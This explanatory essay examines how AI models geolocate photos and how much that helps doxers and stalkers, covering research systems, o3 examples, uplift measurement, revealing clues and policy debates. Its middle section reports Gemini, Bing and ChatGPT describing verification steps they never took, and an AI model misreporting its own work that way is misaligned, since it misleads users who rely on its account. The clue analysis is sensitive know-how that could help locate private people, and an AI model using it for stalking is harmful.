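# Locating people from their photos with AI: how much easier it makes doxing and stalking

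## Photo geolocation, doxing and what uplift means

Photo geolocation means working out where a photo was taken from visible details such as road markings, plants, house styles and the lettering on signs. Journalists do it to check pictures, hobbyists do it as a sport, and since 2008 computer scientists have built programs that do it automatically. General-purpose AI models can now do it too, for anyone who uploads a picture and asks. Some people who post photos of themselves or their surroundings are hiding from someone. People disagree about how much the models add to what an untrained person could already do to find them, and about whether the models should refuse such requests, answer them, or answer only in part.

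People can often locate a photo without studying the image, because phones can save their coordinates in the photo's metadata, the data stored in the file alongside the image. Anyone who gets the original file can read those coordinates. A screenshot of the photo lacks them, so anyone trying to locate it must rely on the visible scene.

The current worry is about AI models that are both vision-language models and reasoning models. A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers train a reasoning model to work through intermediate steps before it answers, often with tools such as web search.

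### Doxing and stalking

In *Doxing*, the philosopher David Douglas (2016) defined doxing as a third party's deliberate release of someone's personal information onto the internet, often to humiliate, threaten, intimidate or punish that person. The word comes from 1990s hacker culture, where people took revenge by "dropping dox" (documents) that revealed a rival's identity. Douglas argues that a doxer makes a checkable link between two pieces of information about the same person, such as a pseudonym and a legal name, or a name and a street address.

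He sorts the cases by what the victim loses. Deanonymizing doxing takes away anonymity, as when *Newsweek* named a man as the inventor of Bitcoin (the man has always denied it). Delegitimizing doxing takes away credibility by publishing something intimate or discreditable. Targeting doxing takes away obscurity by telling people where they can physically find someone, typically at home or at work.

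Photo geolocation mainly helps with targeting, because it directly gives a location. It can also help with deanonymizing, since an address is a good starting point for learning other things about whoever lives there.

Obscurity is a weaker protection than secrecy. Anyone walking past a house can see it, and the woman inside is protected because strangers don't know she lives there. Douglas gives the example of the Nuremberg Files, a website that began in 1997 and listed American doctors who performed abortions, along with details of their families. Some of that information, such as clinic addresses, was already public, but he still counts the site as targeting doxing because of how it gathered and presented the details. He accepts that exposing wrongdoing can sometimes justify taking away a person's anonymity or credibility, provided the doxer reveals no more than the exposure needs. He finds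 no such justification for targeting, which deliberately raises the risk of physical harm.

Stalking is a course of conduct in which someone repeatedly follows, watches or contacts a person who does not want it, in a way that makes her afraid, though legal definitions vary in the details. Doxing is an act of publication. A single post is enough, and the person who writes it may never go near the victim. Douglas describes doxing as an aid to stalking, and the two often go together, but photo geolocation can also help a stalker who publishes nothing. Suppose a man asks a chatbot where his former girlfriend took a photo, gets the right answer, and tells nobody. He may still be outside her door that evening, but he has doxed no one by Douglas's definition, so a count of doxing incidents would not include him.

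### From tagged photos to o3

Automated photo geolocation grew out of metadata. By the late 2000s, people had uploaded millions of photos with coordinates still in the files, which gave researchers a large set of pictures with known locations. *IM2GPS* (Hays and Efros, 2008) describes a program that compared a new photo's general visual features with those of more than six million such pictures and estimated its location from the closest matches. The program did up to 30 times better than chance but was still wrong most of the time. Among other mistakes, it matched the Sydney Opera House to a hotel in Mississippi and a bridge in London, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *Carnegie Mellon System Estimates Geographic Location of Photos* (2008).

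Researchers usually score a geolocation guess by whether it falls within 1 km of the true place (street level), 25 km (city), 200 km (region), 750 km (country) or 2,500 km (continent). The term "street level" overstates the precision of the first threshold, because a circle with a radius of 1 km covers about three square kilometers, which in a city can hold thousands of homes.

Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin (2016) replaced matching with classification in *PlaNet*. They divided the earth's surface into 26,263 cells, with smaller cells where people take more photos, and trained a neural network on 91 million photos with coordinates in their metadata. The network estimates the probability that a new photo was taken in each cell. On 2.3 million photos from the sharing site Flickr, most with few or no clues to their location, it correctly placed 3.6% at street level, 10.1% at city level and 28.4%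 at country level.

PlaNet also played GeoGuessr, an online game in which players guess the location of a Street View scene on a map. It won 28 of 50 rounds against ten well-traveled people, a result Weyand and colleagues called superhuman. The median error was about 1,130 km for PlaNet and 2,320 km for the people. Neither located any scene with city-level accuracy, so a system can beat people at this task and still be useless for finding anyone.

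A less famous result in the same paper may matter more for privacy. Weyand and colleagues also ran a second version on photo albums, so that a picture with clear clues could help place the vaguer ones around it. The share of photos in these albums placed at street level rose from 14.9% to 32.0%. Most tests since have scored photos one at a time, but someone trying to find a particular person will often have that person's whole feed.

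The next major system was PIGEON, which Haas, Skreta and colleagues at Stanford trained on Street View scenes (*PIGEON*, 2023). It beat one of the world's best GeoGuessr professionals in all six games they played. On 5,000 test locations, 40.4% of its guesses were within 25 km of the correct location and 5.4% were within 1 km. For each guess it had four images covering the full circle around the camera, which show more than an ordinary photo does. Haas and colleagues wrote that systems like theirs could not yet make street-level predictions reliably, but they released only the code and withheld the trained model because of the risk of misuse if precision improved.

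General-purpose models were reaching a similar level. When OpenAI added image input to GPT-4, its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023) listed geolocation among the privacy risks because it could reveal the whereabouts of people who wanted to keep them private. The company was somewhat reassured that the model usually couldn't narrow a location down further than the city.

On 16 April 2025 OpenAI released two reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes their new ability to crop, rotate and zoom in on a picture while reasoning, and to combine this with web search. By the next day, BGR's *ChatGPT can now guess where a photo was taken* (2025) was reporting a viral trend of people giving the models their own photos to locate.

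The evidence from those weeks is mostly anecdotal. PetaPixel's *ChatGPT Is Scary Good at Guessing the Location of a Photo* (2025) reports five correct answers out of eight. One was an Istanbul street scene, though the model confidently named the wrong district when asked for the exact area. Another seems to be a pavilion in Athens, which the model placed in a park a mile away. A courtyard in Prague was counted as wrong, though it was a 12-minute walk from the spot the model named. Whether five out of eight is a good score depends on how close a guess needs to be.

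The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in *Watching o3 guess a photo’s location is surreal, dystopian and wildly entertaining*, gave o3 a bland picture of a road, a house and some hills, taken from a bar near his home in El Granada, California. After nearly seven minutes, the model gave a first guess that was about 200 miles off and a second that was right. Willison then discovered that o3 had access to his approximate location, which undermines that example. He therefore tried photos from rural Madagascar and Buenos Aires, with the metadata removed, and got convincing answers for both.

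The most widely shared example came from a Vox story by the journalist Kelsey Piper, which PetaPixel's *When AI Can Geolocate a Photo* (2025) retells. She gave o3 a photo of a beach showing only sand, waves and a cloudy sky, and it correctly named where her family was on vacation. OpenAI responded to the trend by saying it had trained its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information and had added safeguards against identifying private individuals in images. PetaPixel objected that a stalker doesn't need the model to reveal such information or identify anyone, because the location is enough. OpenAI has since replaced o3 in ChatGPT with newer models, but the objection applies equally to them.

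### Uplift as a difference between two conditions

None of these stories settles how much a would-be stalker gains. The usual word for that gain is uplift: what a person can do with an AI model beyond what the same person could do with the tools already available. It is a difference between two conditions,

$$\text{uplift} = \bar{Y}_{\text{with the model}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{without the model}}$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average result in each condition, for instance the share of photos that people place within 1 km. The same person cannot attempt the same photo afresh twice, so the clean way to estimate the difference is to assign similar people at random to two groups. As *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, explains, researchers often give one group the AI tools and the other only basic internet access.

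People use the word "uplift" loosely. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) collects conflicting definitions: some cover any gain in human performance from access to AI, some cover only help to bad actors, and OpenAI has used the word for how much one model version improves on the last, with no people in the comparison. A closely related idea is marginal risk, which Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) use in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* to mean the risk a model adds beyond existing technology such as web search. They found that most studies of misuse had not clearly measured it.

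Three comparisons tend to get mixed up when the subject is photos.

Many of the headline results compare a model alone with a person alone. PlaNet's 50 rounds and PIGEON's six games both did this. *o3 Beats a Master-Level Geoguessr Player* (Willison, 2025) describes a similar match, in which o3 narrowly beat a player just short of the game's top division. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compared models with 268 non-experts, meaning people who can search the internet but have little or no training in photo geolocation. These results show what the models can do, but as estimates of uplift they can be too high or too low. A person with a model might do better than the model alone, by ruling out guesses that do not fit what they already know, or worse, by believing a confident mistake. The human players may also be handicapped, as in the PlaNet match, where Weyand and colleagues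 did not let them pan or zoom, to keep the match fair to the program.

Another common comparison is between a novice who has a model and an expert who does not. This tests whether the model can replace training, and so how many more people can now do what used to take a specialist. It is a poor measure of how much the model helps the novice. He may improve a lot and still fall well short of the expert, or he may match the expert on photos he could have placed without help, such as those of the Eiffel Tower.

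The relevant comparison for stalking is between how well an untrained person does with a model and how well a similar person does with ordinary search, online maps and reverse image search (a search engine that takes a picture and returns matching or similar ones). This is the difference in the formula, and it measures how much the models add.

Even then, one has to decide whose uplift to measure. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that a study should base its definition of uplift on an explicit model of the risk, and that advice applies well here. A former partner who already knows which city a woman has moved to gains nothing from a model that names the city. He needs her location to within a kilometer, which PIGEON managed for about one scene in twenty. A stranger who knows nothing about her might gain a good deal from the city alone.

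The "without" condition is also changing. STREAM points out that search engines now have AI built into them, so a group with only the internet may still be getting AI help. The right baseline also depends on the policy question. The older tools are the right baseline for measuring what AI models as a whole have added. But if the question is what one company would achieve by making its model refuse, the baseline includes every other model that still answers. The uplift from that one product could then be close to zero even when the uplift from the technology is large.

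Accuracy is the most commonly measured part of uplift, but a model that doesn't raise the best achievable accuracy can still let more people achieve it. For example, surfers told Piper that the waves, slope and sand in her beach photo held plenty of information, so some people could perhaps have located it before o3 existed. She could not have, and neither could most people who might have wished her harm. The model reduced the skill needed. The time and money needed fell too. Locating Willison's photo took under seven minutes, nearly all of it the model's time, on a plan that cost $20 a month.

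When each attempt takes less money and time, one person can also try more targets. Douglas observed in 2016 that the internet already let almost anyone with "the desire and the time" build a dossier on someone. A person fixated on a single victim has both, and may gain little from saving a few evenings' work. The saving matters more to someone with a passing grudge who would otherwise have given up, or to someone working through a long list of strangers.

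## How investigators and reasoning models work out where a photo was taken

Locating an ordinary photo takes knowledge that most people lack, such as what a Portuguese signpost looks like, as well as patience and a way to check the answer. AI models have much of the knowledge. It is less clear whether they also supply the patience and the checking, which affects how well an untrained person could locate photos with one.

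### Narrowing down

Radu Casapu, a city planning student at Georgia Tech, won the 2025 GeoGuessr World Cup. Georgia Tech's *Researchers Use GeoGuessr Champion to Test Geolocation Accuracy in VLMs* describes how he worked out where one picture of a road was taken. A house in the distance had white walls and a red hip roof (one that slopes down on all sides), which suggested Spain or Portugal. The trees looked like eucalyptus, so he thought of northern Portugal or Galicia, the Spanish region that borders it. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so he correctly answered Galicia.

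Casapu uses what he calls a "top-down approach". He starts with things like roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country. Once he knows the country, he looks at vegetation, landscape and architecture, where the differences are subtler.

How much a clue is worth depends on how much more common it is in one place than in another. If A and B are two candidate places, the rule is

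$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{clue})}{P(B \mid \text{clue})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{clue} \mid A)}{P(\text{clue} \mid B)}$$

The left side gives the odds of A against B after seeing the clue. The right side multiplies the odds beforehand by how much likelier the clue is in A than in B. Eucalyptus grows in both Galicia and northern Portugal, so it hardly changes the odds between them. But suppose, with invented figures, that flat, wide signposts stood along 60% of Galician roads and 3% of Portuguese ones. Seeing one would multiply the odds on Galicia by 20. Casapu presumably doesn't do this calculation, but he does need a rough idea of both percentages. Someone who knew Spanish roads but had never looked at a Portuguese one could not tell whether the signposts helped distinguish the two places.

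This part takes a lot of learned knowledge. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) collected 800 written explanations from Casapu and two other players in the top 0.01% of GeoGuessr, covering 500 Street View scenes. The experts cited infrastructure such as poles and bollards most often, followed by vegetation and architecture. They also used cues that exist only in the game, such as the Street View car and the quality of its camera, so their results in the game may overstate how well they would do with a stranger's snapshot.

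### Searching and checking

Investigators have to check their own answers, unlike GeoGuessr players, who are shown the correct location after each guess. Much of the published method comes from Bellingcat, a group that does open-source investigation, which is research using only publicly available material such as posts, maps and satellite images.

In *Building expertise through UGC verification*, Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, describes the first video he located, during the Libyan civil war in 2011. It showed a tank driving past a mosque in what was supposedly the small town of Tiji. Satellite images showed one major road through Tiji, with one mosque on it. Higgins compared the positions of the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall with those in the video, and they matched. Other details in the rest of the video matched too. None of this took much knowledge of Libya. The important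 step was to check the claimed location against images from another source.

Higgins was lucky to have a town to start from. Bellingcat (2023) notes that knowing where to start looking can be the trickiest part. Its investigators have started from soil color, minarets and plants.

A bad starting point can prolong a search. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* gives Bellingcat's account of one that took 19 months, on and off. On 16 July 2014, a Ukrainian military television channel broadcast footage of Buk missile launchers in a field. The filming location mattered because a Buk missile brought down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine the next day, and many people, especially in the Russian media, thought the footage was damning for Ukraine.

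Ukraine's defense ministry said the field was near an airfield at Kramatorsk, but searchers found no match within 10 km of it. They also assumed a tower in the background was a television tower and compared the scene with the sites of such towers, of which Ukraine has more than 150, but it was apparently a radio tower. The breakthrough was a video of a concert or similar event at the same base, with the same tower in the background. A Ukrainian source also named the nearest village, and the site turned out to be more than 150 km from the crash.

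Bellingcat blames the delay partly on fixating on a single detail. The search mostly took patience, including a willingness to abandon a lead after spending months on it. The investigators kept rejecting places that looked wrong and accepted one only when independent footage matched.

### How a reasoning model does it

In *Not Where You Think*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) divide a model's work into four stages. The model picks out clues to the location, connects them with geographic knowledge, narrows the possibilities from country down to street, and chooses a point. This is close to Casapu's top-down approach, except that a model can also search the web while it works.

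In one example, a model analyzed a photo of a shopping street with holiday lights. It listed the storefronts of three retail and restaurant chains, the streetlights, and the red curbs. It narrowed the location from the United States to Texas, then to Austin, then to one development in the north of the city. It also named an apartment building as the camera's location.

The step to Texas is odd because the evidence given for it, that the three chains occur together, is also the evidence given for the particular development. The written steps look like steady narrowing, but they would read the same whether the model worked down from the state or first recognized the development, or found it by searching, and filled in the state afterward.

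This uncertainty applies to most research on how the models do it, because the main evidence is what the models write. Luo and colleagues had three people read the written reasoning that accompanied answers from four reasoning models. In 98% of the samples, they judged that the model had picked out visual clues and combined them with knowledge of the world. This describes the text adequately but does not prove that the clues produced the answer.

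Researchers can test which clues a model relies on by covering parts of a photo. Luo and colleagues gave o3 a picture of a church in Suzhou, China, and it named the exact place. When they covered the church's steel cross, it could identify only the city, which it inferred from the water and skyline. But in a photo from Cleveland, it still found the right spot from the waterfront and some railroad tracks after they covered the main clue. The clues seem to matter, though some can replace others.

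Combining clues from several pictures also helps narrow down a location. Luo and colleagues took two frames from a video shot from a fixed position in Los Angeles. o3 was wrong by about 3 km when given either frame alone, but produced the exact address when given both. This fits the earlier finding by Weyand and colleagues that albums are easier to locate than single photos.

Tools such as zoom and search also help. On 50 street scenes from around the United States, o3 placed 16% within 1,850 feet (564 m) of the right spot without tools and 34% with them. California privacy law uses that radius to define precise geolocation. The sample is small, but the improvement is plausible because zooming brings out small details and searching can reveal what they mean.

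### Which clues fix the region and which fix the spot

Shi and colleagues counted the clues in one model's reasoning about 525 outdoor photos, chosen to exclude famous landmarks and other giveaways. The table compares how often the most common kinds of clue appeared in its reasoning for photos it placed within 1 km and for those it placed only to within 200 km.

| Photos placed within 1 km | Share | Photos placed coarsely | Share |
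|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 69.2% | Type of environment | 79.7% |
| Small built details ("micro-infrastructure") | 65.7% | Plants | 75.4% |
| Building architecture | 55.9% | Climate | 75.4% |
| Road infrastructure | 54.5% | Terrain | 48.3% |
| Language or script | 32.9% | Residential architecture | 19.5% |

A climate or a kind of tree extends over hundreds of kilometers, so it can only narrow a photo down to a region. A particular shop sign may exist in only one place, so someone who avoids landmarks in her photos may still reveal her location if a small sign is visible in the background.

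The percentages don't measure how much each clue helps the model. Photos with legible signs are easier to place precisely, so signs would appear more often in that column even if the model reasoned the same way about every picture. Shi and colleagues also left out the photos that the model got badly wrong, so a clue that led to the right street in one photo and the wrong continent in another would be counted only for its success.

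Luo and colleagues did a similar analysis on photos from DoxBench, their collection of 500 pictures from California. They concentrated on photos of homes and their immediate surroundings, some of them with an identifiable person in the picture. From three models they took 596 answers that named the right metropolitan area, and had another model sort the clues into categories. It ended up with 102. The ten most used were:

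- regional visual styles
- architectural styles
- vegetation
- license plate patterns
- the text of street signs
- house numbers
- lighting conditions, including weather
- road layout
- the text of traffic regulation signs
- trash and recycling containers

Trash cans are a good example of a clue that few people would think to hide. Some cities have their own colors or logos for them, so a can outside a house reveals more about the location than the house does. House numbers and street signs are more obvious clues. Luo and colleagues object that the models use such details without restriction, even when the picture shows a private home.

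The two lists differ partly because the samples differ. Shi and colleagues used photos from around the world, where plants and climate can help tell continents apart. Those clues are less useful within one state, although models still mention them often. Luo and colleagues also counted only successful answers, so neither analysis shows which clues are most often misleading.

### One photo in detail

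Willison published much of what o3 wrote about his picture of a road, a house and some hills. The model's reasoning began with the mistaken claim that it could not see images and would have to rely on metadata. It then described the picture, calling the house light green, though Willison describes it as cream. It noted olive trees and California poppies, and suggested Cambria or Morro Bay, two towns on the central California coast.

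Next the model wrote a short program to crop and enlarge a car's license plate. It made 25 crops in all. Willison suspects that enlarging details helps because the model processes pictures at low resolution, though 25 crops seemed a little performative to him.

The model's final answer listed its evidence in a table. The plate indicated California, and the poppies, olive tree and gray sky indicated the central coast. The pastel cottages were typical of beach towns between Santa Cruz and Pismo, and the green hills looked like the coastal ranges. From this, the model chose Cambria and named a part of the town and a nearby street. Its next guess, the area around Half Moon Bay and El Granada, was correct.

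The broad clues were enough to place the photo in the right kind of town on the right coast, but nothing in the table points to Cambria over other small towns along that shore. The poppies, the olive tree and the sky all indicate the same climate, so together they narrow the location little more than one of them would alone. The license plate was the most promising source of a more specific location, but it identified only the state. Nothing visible in the photo supported the street the model named.

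The second guess, El Granada, is stranger because it lies north of Santa Cruz, outside the stretch of coast that the model had just given for its cottages. Willison had considered whether the model was using information other than the image itself. He had turned off ChatGPT's memory of his earlier conversations, and he argued that a model that had read the photo's coordinates would not have guessed Cambria first. A screenshot without metadata worked just as well. But o3 turned out to have an approximate location, Half Moon Bay, and none of these checks ruled out that this had helped it.

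o3 ranked Cambria first, which suggests that it did not simply repeat that location, but its second guess may still have come from the location rather than the picture. Google's Gemini used such information more openly, beginning its answer by mentioning that its current location was El Granada. When Willison tried a version of Gemini without that information, it confidently but wrongly named the patio of a restaurant in Cayucos. Claude 3.7 Sonnet answered only that the photo showed a small or medium-sized coastal town in California, which was correct and about as specific as the picture allowed.

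People who test a model on photos taken near home may overestimate its ability, because it may already have their location. This wouldn't help a man looking for a woman in another city, since the model would have his location rather than hers. Willison's later tests, with photos from Madagascar and Buenos Aires, are closer to that situation and so are better evidence of what the model could do.

### Why a fluent explanation can be wrong

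Talreja and colleagues tested whether models' explanations resemble those of experts. They had an AI model compare each point in one explanation with the points in another. Precision (P) is the average score for how well the expert's explanation supports the model's points, and recall (R) is the reverse. The combined score is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

and runs from 0 to 100. The human experts averaged about 57 when compared with one another, since two experts often notice different things. The best model, GPT-4.1, scored 44. As a baseline, Talreja and colleagues told a language model the city and country, without showing it the photo, and had it write an explanation. It scored 18. Four small open-weight models that did see the photos scored between 22 and 29, not far above an invention.

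The more accurate models did not always give better explanations. Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right country for 91% of the scenes, about as often as the weakest of the three experts, but its explanations scored 43. GPT-4.1 gave the best explanations of any model but named the right country for only 78% of the scenes, the lowest figure among the five commercial models.

The score measures agreement with experts, so a model could lose marks for pointing to a real clue that the expert had not mentioned. The experts also had the game's compass, which the models did not. So some of the gap between 44 and 57 may not reflect a fault in the models.

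The individual errors are harder to excuse. Gemini 2.5 Pro placed a Czech road in Germany because of a white post with an orange reflector, which it described as the standard German design. In terms of the odds above, its reasoning covered how common the post is in Germany but not how common it is in Czechia. Llama 3.2 cited a blue sky with white clouds as evidence for the Australian state of Victoria, though that clue would fit almost anywhere. Models also missed small details that the experts had used, such as the striped ends of a bridge in Panama and distant snow poles in Norway.

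Talreja and colleagues trace many of these errors to the models' tendency to jump to a conclusion and then present details as support for it. In the worst cases, the models made up details to fit. When a model has already settled on an answer, a longer explanation is no more reliable than a short one, because none of the details could have changed that answer.

The models also reported checks they had not made. For a scene from Ukraine, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed the exact location, although it had no access to any tools. Bellingcat's *Can AI Chatbots Be Used for Geolocation?* described the same problem in 2023. Microsoft's Bing chatbot listed the steps an investigator would take and then gave made-up results for them, including camera settings for a photo with no such metadata and a link to an online album that did not exist.

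Current models are much better than earlier ones at finding places, but their accounts of how they did it are still not always accurate. In *明查·实验室｜AI地理定位能力已超人类？* (2026), fact-checkers at the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻 (The Paper) tested six models and tools on ten photos from colleagues' phones. The models' answers sometimes described using map tools that the models could not fully operate. ChatGPT, running on GPT-6, wrote afterward that it had not really compared the terrain in Google Earth.

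The fact-checkers also noticed that ChatGPT and DeepSeek tended to take a distinctive detail and search for it, while Gemini and the Chinese chatbot Doubao tended to list features of the landscape and buildings and combine them. For a seaside photo from Chile, ChatGPT started from the pier and found a government decree that mentioned a pier, a promenade and a boathouse in a particular bay. Gemini started from the lens-shaped clouds, which form when strong, moist winds cross mountains.

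Searching is quick when the photo contains something distinctive, but the fact-checkers warn that if the first guess is wrong, further searching tends to turn up material that seems to support it. The decree, for example, established only that the bay had the right kinds of structure, which many bays do. Higgins's test in Tiji was more demanding because the minaret, the dome and the wall all had to stand in the right positions, and any one out of place could have shown him that he was wrong.

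Bellingcat's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* included a photo of the beach at Noordwijk, in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many older models based their answer on the wheel and named Scheveningen, a Dutch resort that also has one. But Scheveningen's wheel stands on a pier, so a single picture of the resort would have exposed the error. GPT-5, in its more careful "Thinking" and "Pro" modes, did worse and chose a beach in France. Google's AI Mode was the only system to name Noordwijk.

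People also can't reliably predict which photos a model will get wrong. The fact-checkers at 澎湃新闻 ranked their ten photos by difficulty and thought the easiest was a Los Angeles street with a clear bus stop sign and a landmark building. Gemini placed it in Japan. All six systems came within 1 km on a photo from Spain that the fact-checkers had ranked in the middle. This was a single run on ten photos, and a second run might have given different results, which is another reason not to trust an answer just because the photo looks easy.

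Shi and colleagues found the same unevenness on a larger scale. Half of their better model's guesses were within about 9 km, but the average error was 521 km because some were far off, including about one in twenty that missed by more than 2,500 km. Someone who sees only one guess can't be sure whether it is close.

Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) reports that models can now do some intelligence tasks that once required scarce, highly trained experts. Bellingcat tested the company's claim that its models were approaching superhuman ability at locating outdoor photos by giving current models 52 photos that had never appeared online (Postma and Ramalho, *Can LLMs Supercharge Geolocations?*, 2026). The best models were very good at finding the general area, but none was close to perfect at finding the exact spot.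 Postma and Ramalho concluded that trustworthy work still needs people. In an April 2025 remark quoted by Willison, Higgins similarly compared the models to an electric whisk, which does the job faster but leaves the cook to check the result.

Better tools may automate some of the checking. Postma and Ramalho report promising early results from software that Bellingcat is developing for AI agents. One open-source program in the Chinese test already compared candidate places with satellite and street-level images, though it did slightly worse than ChatGPT on the typical photo.

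For now, the weakness gives only limited protection, because checking a suggested place is usually much easier than finding it. Casapu needed years of accumulated detail to get from a roof to Galicia. Someone who has a suggested place needs only another picture of it and the patience to compare the two, and a determined pursuer is likely to have that patience. If no such picture exists, he may not be able to tell a correct answer from a convincing mistake, and if he acts on a mistake, he will go to the wrong person's home.

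## Three views of the risk and of what models should do

A model that can name a likely place within minutes is useful to both fact-checkers and stalkers, and it usually can't distinguish between them. Some people conclude that models should withhold locations by default. Others think models should normally answer, because they only speed up work that people could already do. A third group thinks whether a model answers should depend on what the photo shows. Most of these people accept exceptions, and the sources usually cited for a position often recommend less than the position implies.

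### Withholding by default

The first argument for withholding photo geolocation is that AI lets people do it without training. 404 Media's *The Powerful AI Tool That Cops (or Stalkers) Can Use to Geolocate* describes GeoSpy, a geolocation tool made by a Boston firm, Graylark Technologies. Professional investigators could already do what GeoSpy does, but they may need years to build up the skill, and GeoSpy let "essentially anyone" do it. Members of the public used the tool for months, and some asked for help stalking specific women. The company's founder pushed back against those requests, and GeoSpy closed public access after 404 Media contacted him for comment.

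Luo and colleagues make the same argument about general-purpose models. They imagine an attacker who is good with technology but untrained in geolocation. He has photos that his target posted, without metadata, and knows nothing else about her, not even her name. They treat this as a baseline, since an attacker who knew more about her would be more dangerous. If he can find her using a model, nearly anyone could do the same.

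Consent is another part of the case. Someone who posts a selfie to show off a haircut doesn't mean to share the house number behind her. People also can hardly have accepted a risk they don't know about, and the campaign group Privacy International says in *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) that most people don't know that widely available AI tools can locate their photos even without GPS metadata.

Answering a request that should have been refused can also do much more harm than refusing a harmless one. A needless refusal mildly annoys a curious user, but telling a dangerous man where a woman's photo was taken can put her at risk. No one can take the answer back, so she may have to move. If a model can't distinguish the two requests, it seems better to err in favor of the person in the photo, who has no say in the conversation.

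Neither source proposes a strict rule, though these premises would support one. Luo and colleagues want "rigorous privacy-related safety alignment", meaning that developers should train models to handle private information safely. They also want researchers to study what models can infer from users' photos, not just what models leak from their training data. They criticize defenses based on written instructions to the model for refusing harmless questions while letting risky ones through.

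Their own scale ranks risk by what the photo shows. A photo of a recognizable person away from home is at the lowest level, because it reveals only where she was at one moment. A photo of a home or its immediate surroundings, with nobody recognizable in it, ranks higher because people keep living there. A photo with both ranks highest. A picture of an empty public square isn't on the scale, so a model that followed the scale could locate the square freely.

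Privacy International worked on its report with three universities, and the UK's AI Security Institute funded the project. Privacy International worries about doxing, threats to women, covert surveillance, discriminatory policing, companies profiting from inferred locations, and people becoming afraid to speak or assemble. It accepts that photo geolocation may help investigative journalists and robot developers. It calls for harmonized approaches to risk assessment, mitigation and governance, and for urgent attention to who is accountable when things go wrong. If chatbots refused to locate photos, that would address only some of these concerns, because a police force can buy its own tool.

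Actual withholding is easier to find in products than in papers. The PIGEON team withheld its trained model, and Claude Sonnet 4 refused most sensitive location requests in a 2026 test. Graylark restricted GeoSpy and now markets it to law enforcement and government agencies. That restriction changed who could get an answer, which would not reassure anyone whose main fear is the police.

*Where on Earth?* (2025), which describes a set of geolocation tests for models, makes a milder proposal. It recommends teaching models when to decline "fine-grained" requests and keeping audit trails when they search the web, so that misuse is harder to automate. Under such a policy, a model might still name the city, which could help a stranger more than a former partner, who may already know it.

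### Answering as a rule

In the best-known statement of the opposite view, which Willison quoted in April 2025, Higgins compared the models to an electric whisk. He said they had improved dramatically at working out where and when images were taken since Bellingcat tested them in 2023. But he told anyone worried about investigators' jobs that moving from a hand whisk to an electric one meant "just the same job done quicker".

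On this view of the risk, the models haven't created a new ability, because a sufficiently motivated person could already locate a photo or find someone to do it. Luo and colleagues cite a good example, a 2019 report in *The Times* that a stalker had worked out the address of a Japanese singer, Ena Matsuoka, from what he saw reflected in her eyes. They staged photos with reflections for their own tests because they feared that models would make this kind of stalking easier. But the stalker did it years before reasoning models existed, and photos with reflections turned out to be the hardest kind for the models to locate.

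The argument also depends on who is asking. If nearly all requests are innocent, a refusal nearly always affects an innocent person. OpenAI said in a statement that visual reasoning made ChatGPT more helpful in accessibility, research and "identifying locations in emergency response" (reprinted in PC Gamer's *There's no need to overshare on social media now that OpenAI's new*, 2025).

Closing a tool also takes it away from people who use it for good. SlashGear's *What Is GeoSpy AI & How Does It Work?* reports that journalists had used GeoSpy to counter disinformation in Ghana and the United States, and that the investigator Nathaniel Fried had used it to track LockBit, a cybercriminal group under sanctions. The article calls the closure understandable but a loss. Honest users generally accept such a restriction and do without the tool, while a stalker can try another product or run an open-weight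 model on his own computer, where no company can monitor him.

Higgins and OpenAI don't go this far. Higgins was talking about investigators' jobs and didn't mention refusals. In the same statement, OpenAI pointed to its refusal training and also said that it monitored for abuse of its privacy policies and acted against it. OpenAI was therefore defending a mixed policy, though PC Gamer pointed out that no one had yet shown that the models would refuse to locate any given image.

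The whisk comparison also leaves open how much a non-expert gains, though it describes uplift for experts well. Higgins can already locate photos by hand, so AI only saves him time. But someone who has never managed to whip egg whites can make his first meringue with an electric whisk, so he can now do something he couldn't do before.

### Deciding image by image

Yang, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language Models Respect Contextual Integrity in Location Disclosure?*, object to any "blanket restriction" on locations. Their example is a 2024 system that lets an administrator limit how precise a model's answers may be, for instance to the city level, whatever the picture shows. Five of the seven authors worked on that system, so they are partly revising their own position. One of them, James Hays, also co-wrote the 2008 IM2GPS paper.

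They contrast a photo of the replica Eiffel Tower in Las Vegas with one of a political protest. Whoever posted the first presumably meant to show where they were, so refusing to locate it protects no one. An exact location for the second could put people at risk, and the photographer may not have realized that anyone could work it out. Bystanders are another reason for care, because they never agreed to be in the picture.

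The reasoning comes from contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum set out in 2004. In her account, whether it is proper to share information depends on the norms of the setting it came from, not simply on whether it is private or public. A woman's neighbors, friends and mail carrier can all know her address without invading her privacy. But if a friend gives it to the man she left, the friend breaks the expectations under which she shared it. The theory therefore explains how doxing can wrong someone by spreading facts that were never secret.

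*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) lists what one has to specify to judge a flow of information: who is sharing it, what it is, who receives it, for what purpose, and under what "transmission principles" (conditions on passing it along, such as confidentiality). In the haircut selfie case, a woman shares her appearance with her followers. If a model tells a stranger where she took the photo, her location reaches someone she didn't choose, for a purpose she didn't have in mind. She isn't there to object, so Yang and colleagues argue that the model has to judge what she would have expected.

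They sort answers into three levels: a refusal or anything vaguer than the country, the country or city, and the exact place. A model over-discloses when its answer is more exact than human judges consider appropriate for the image, and under-discloses when it is less exact. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the same levels in *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure*. They argue that if a model answers the same question about a private home and a public landmark in the same way, it will either expose the home or be needlessly unhelpful about the landmark.

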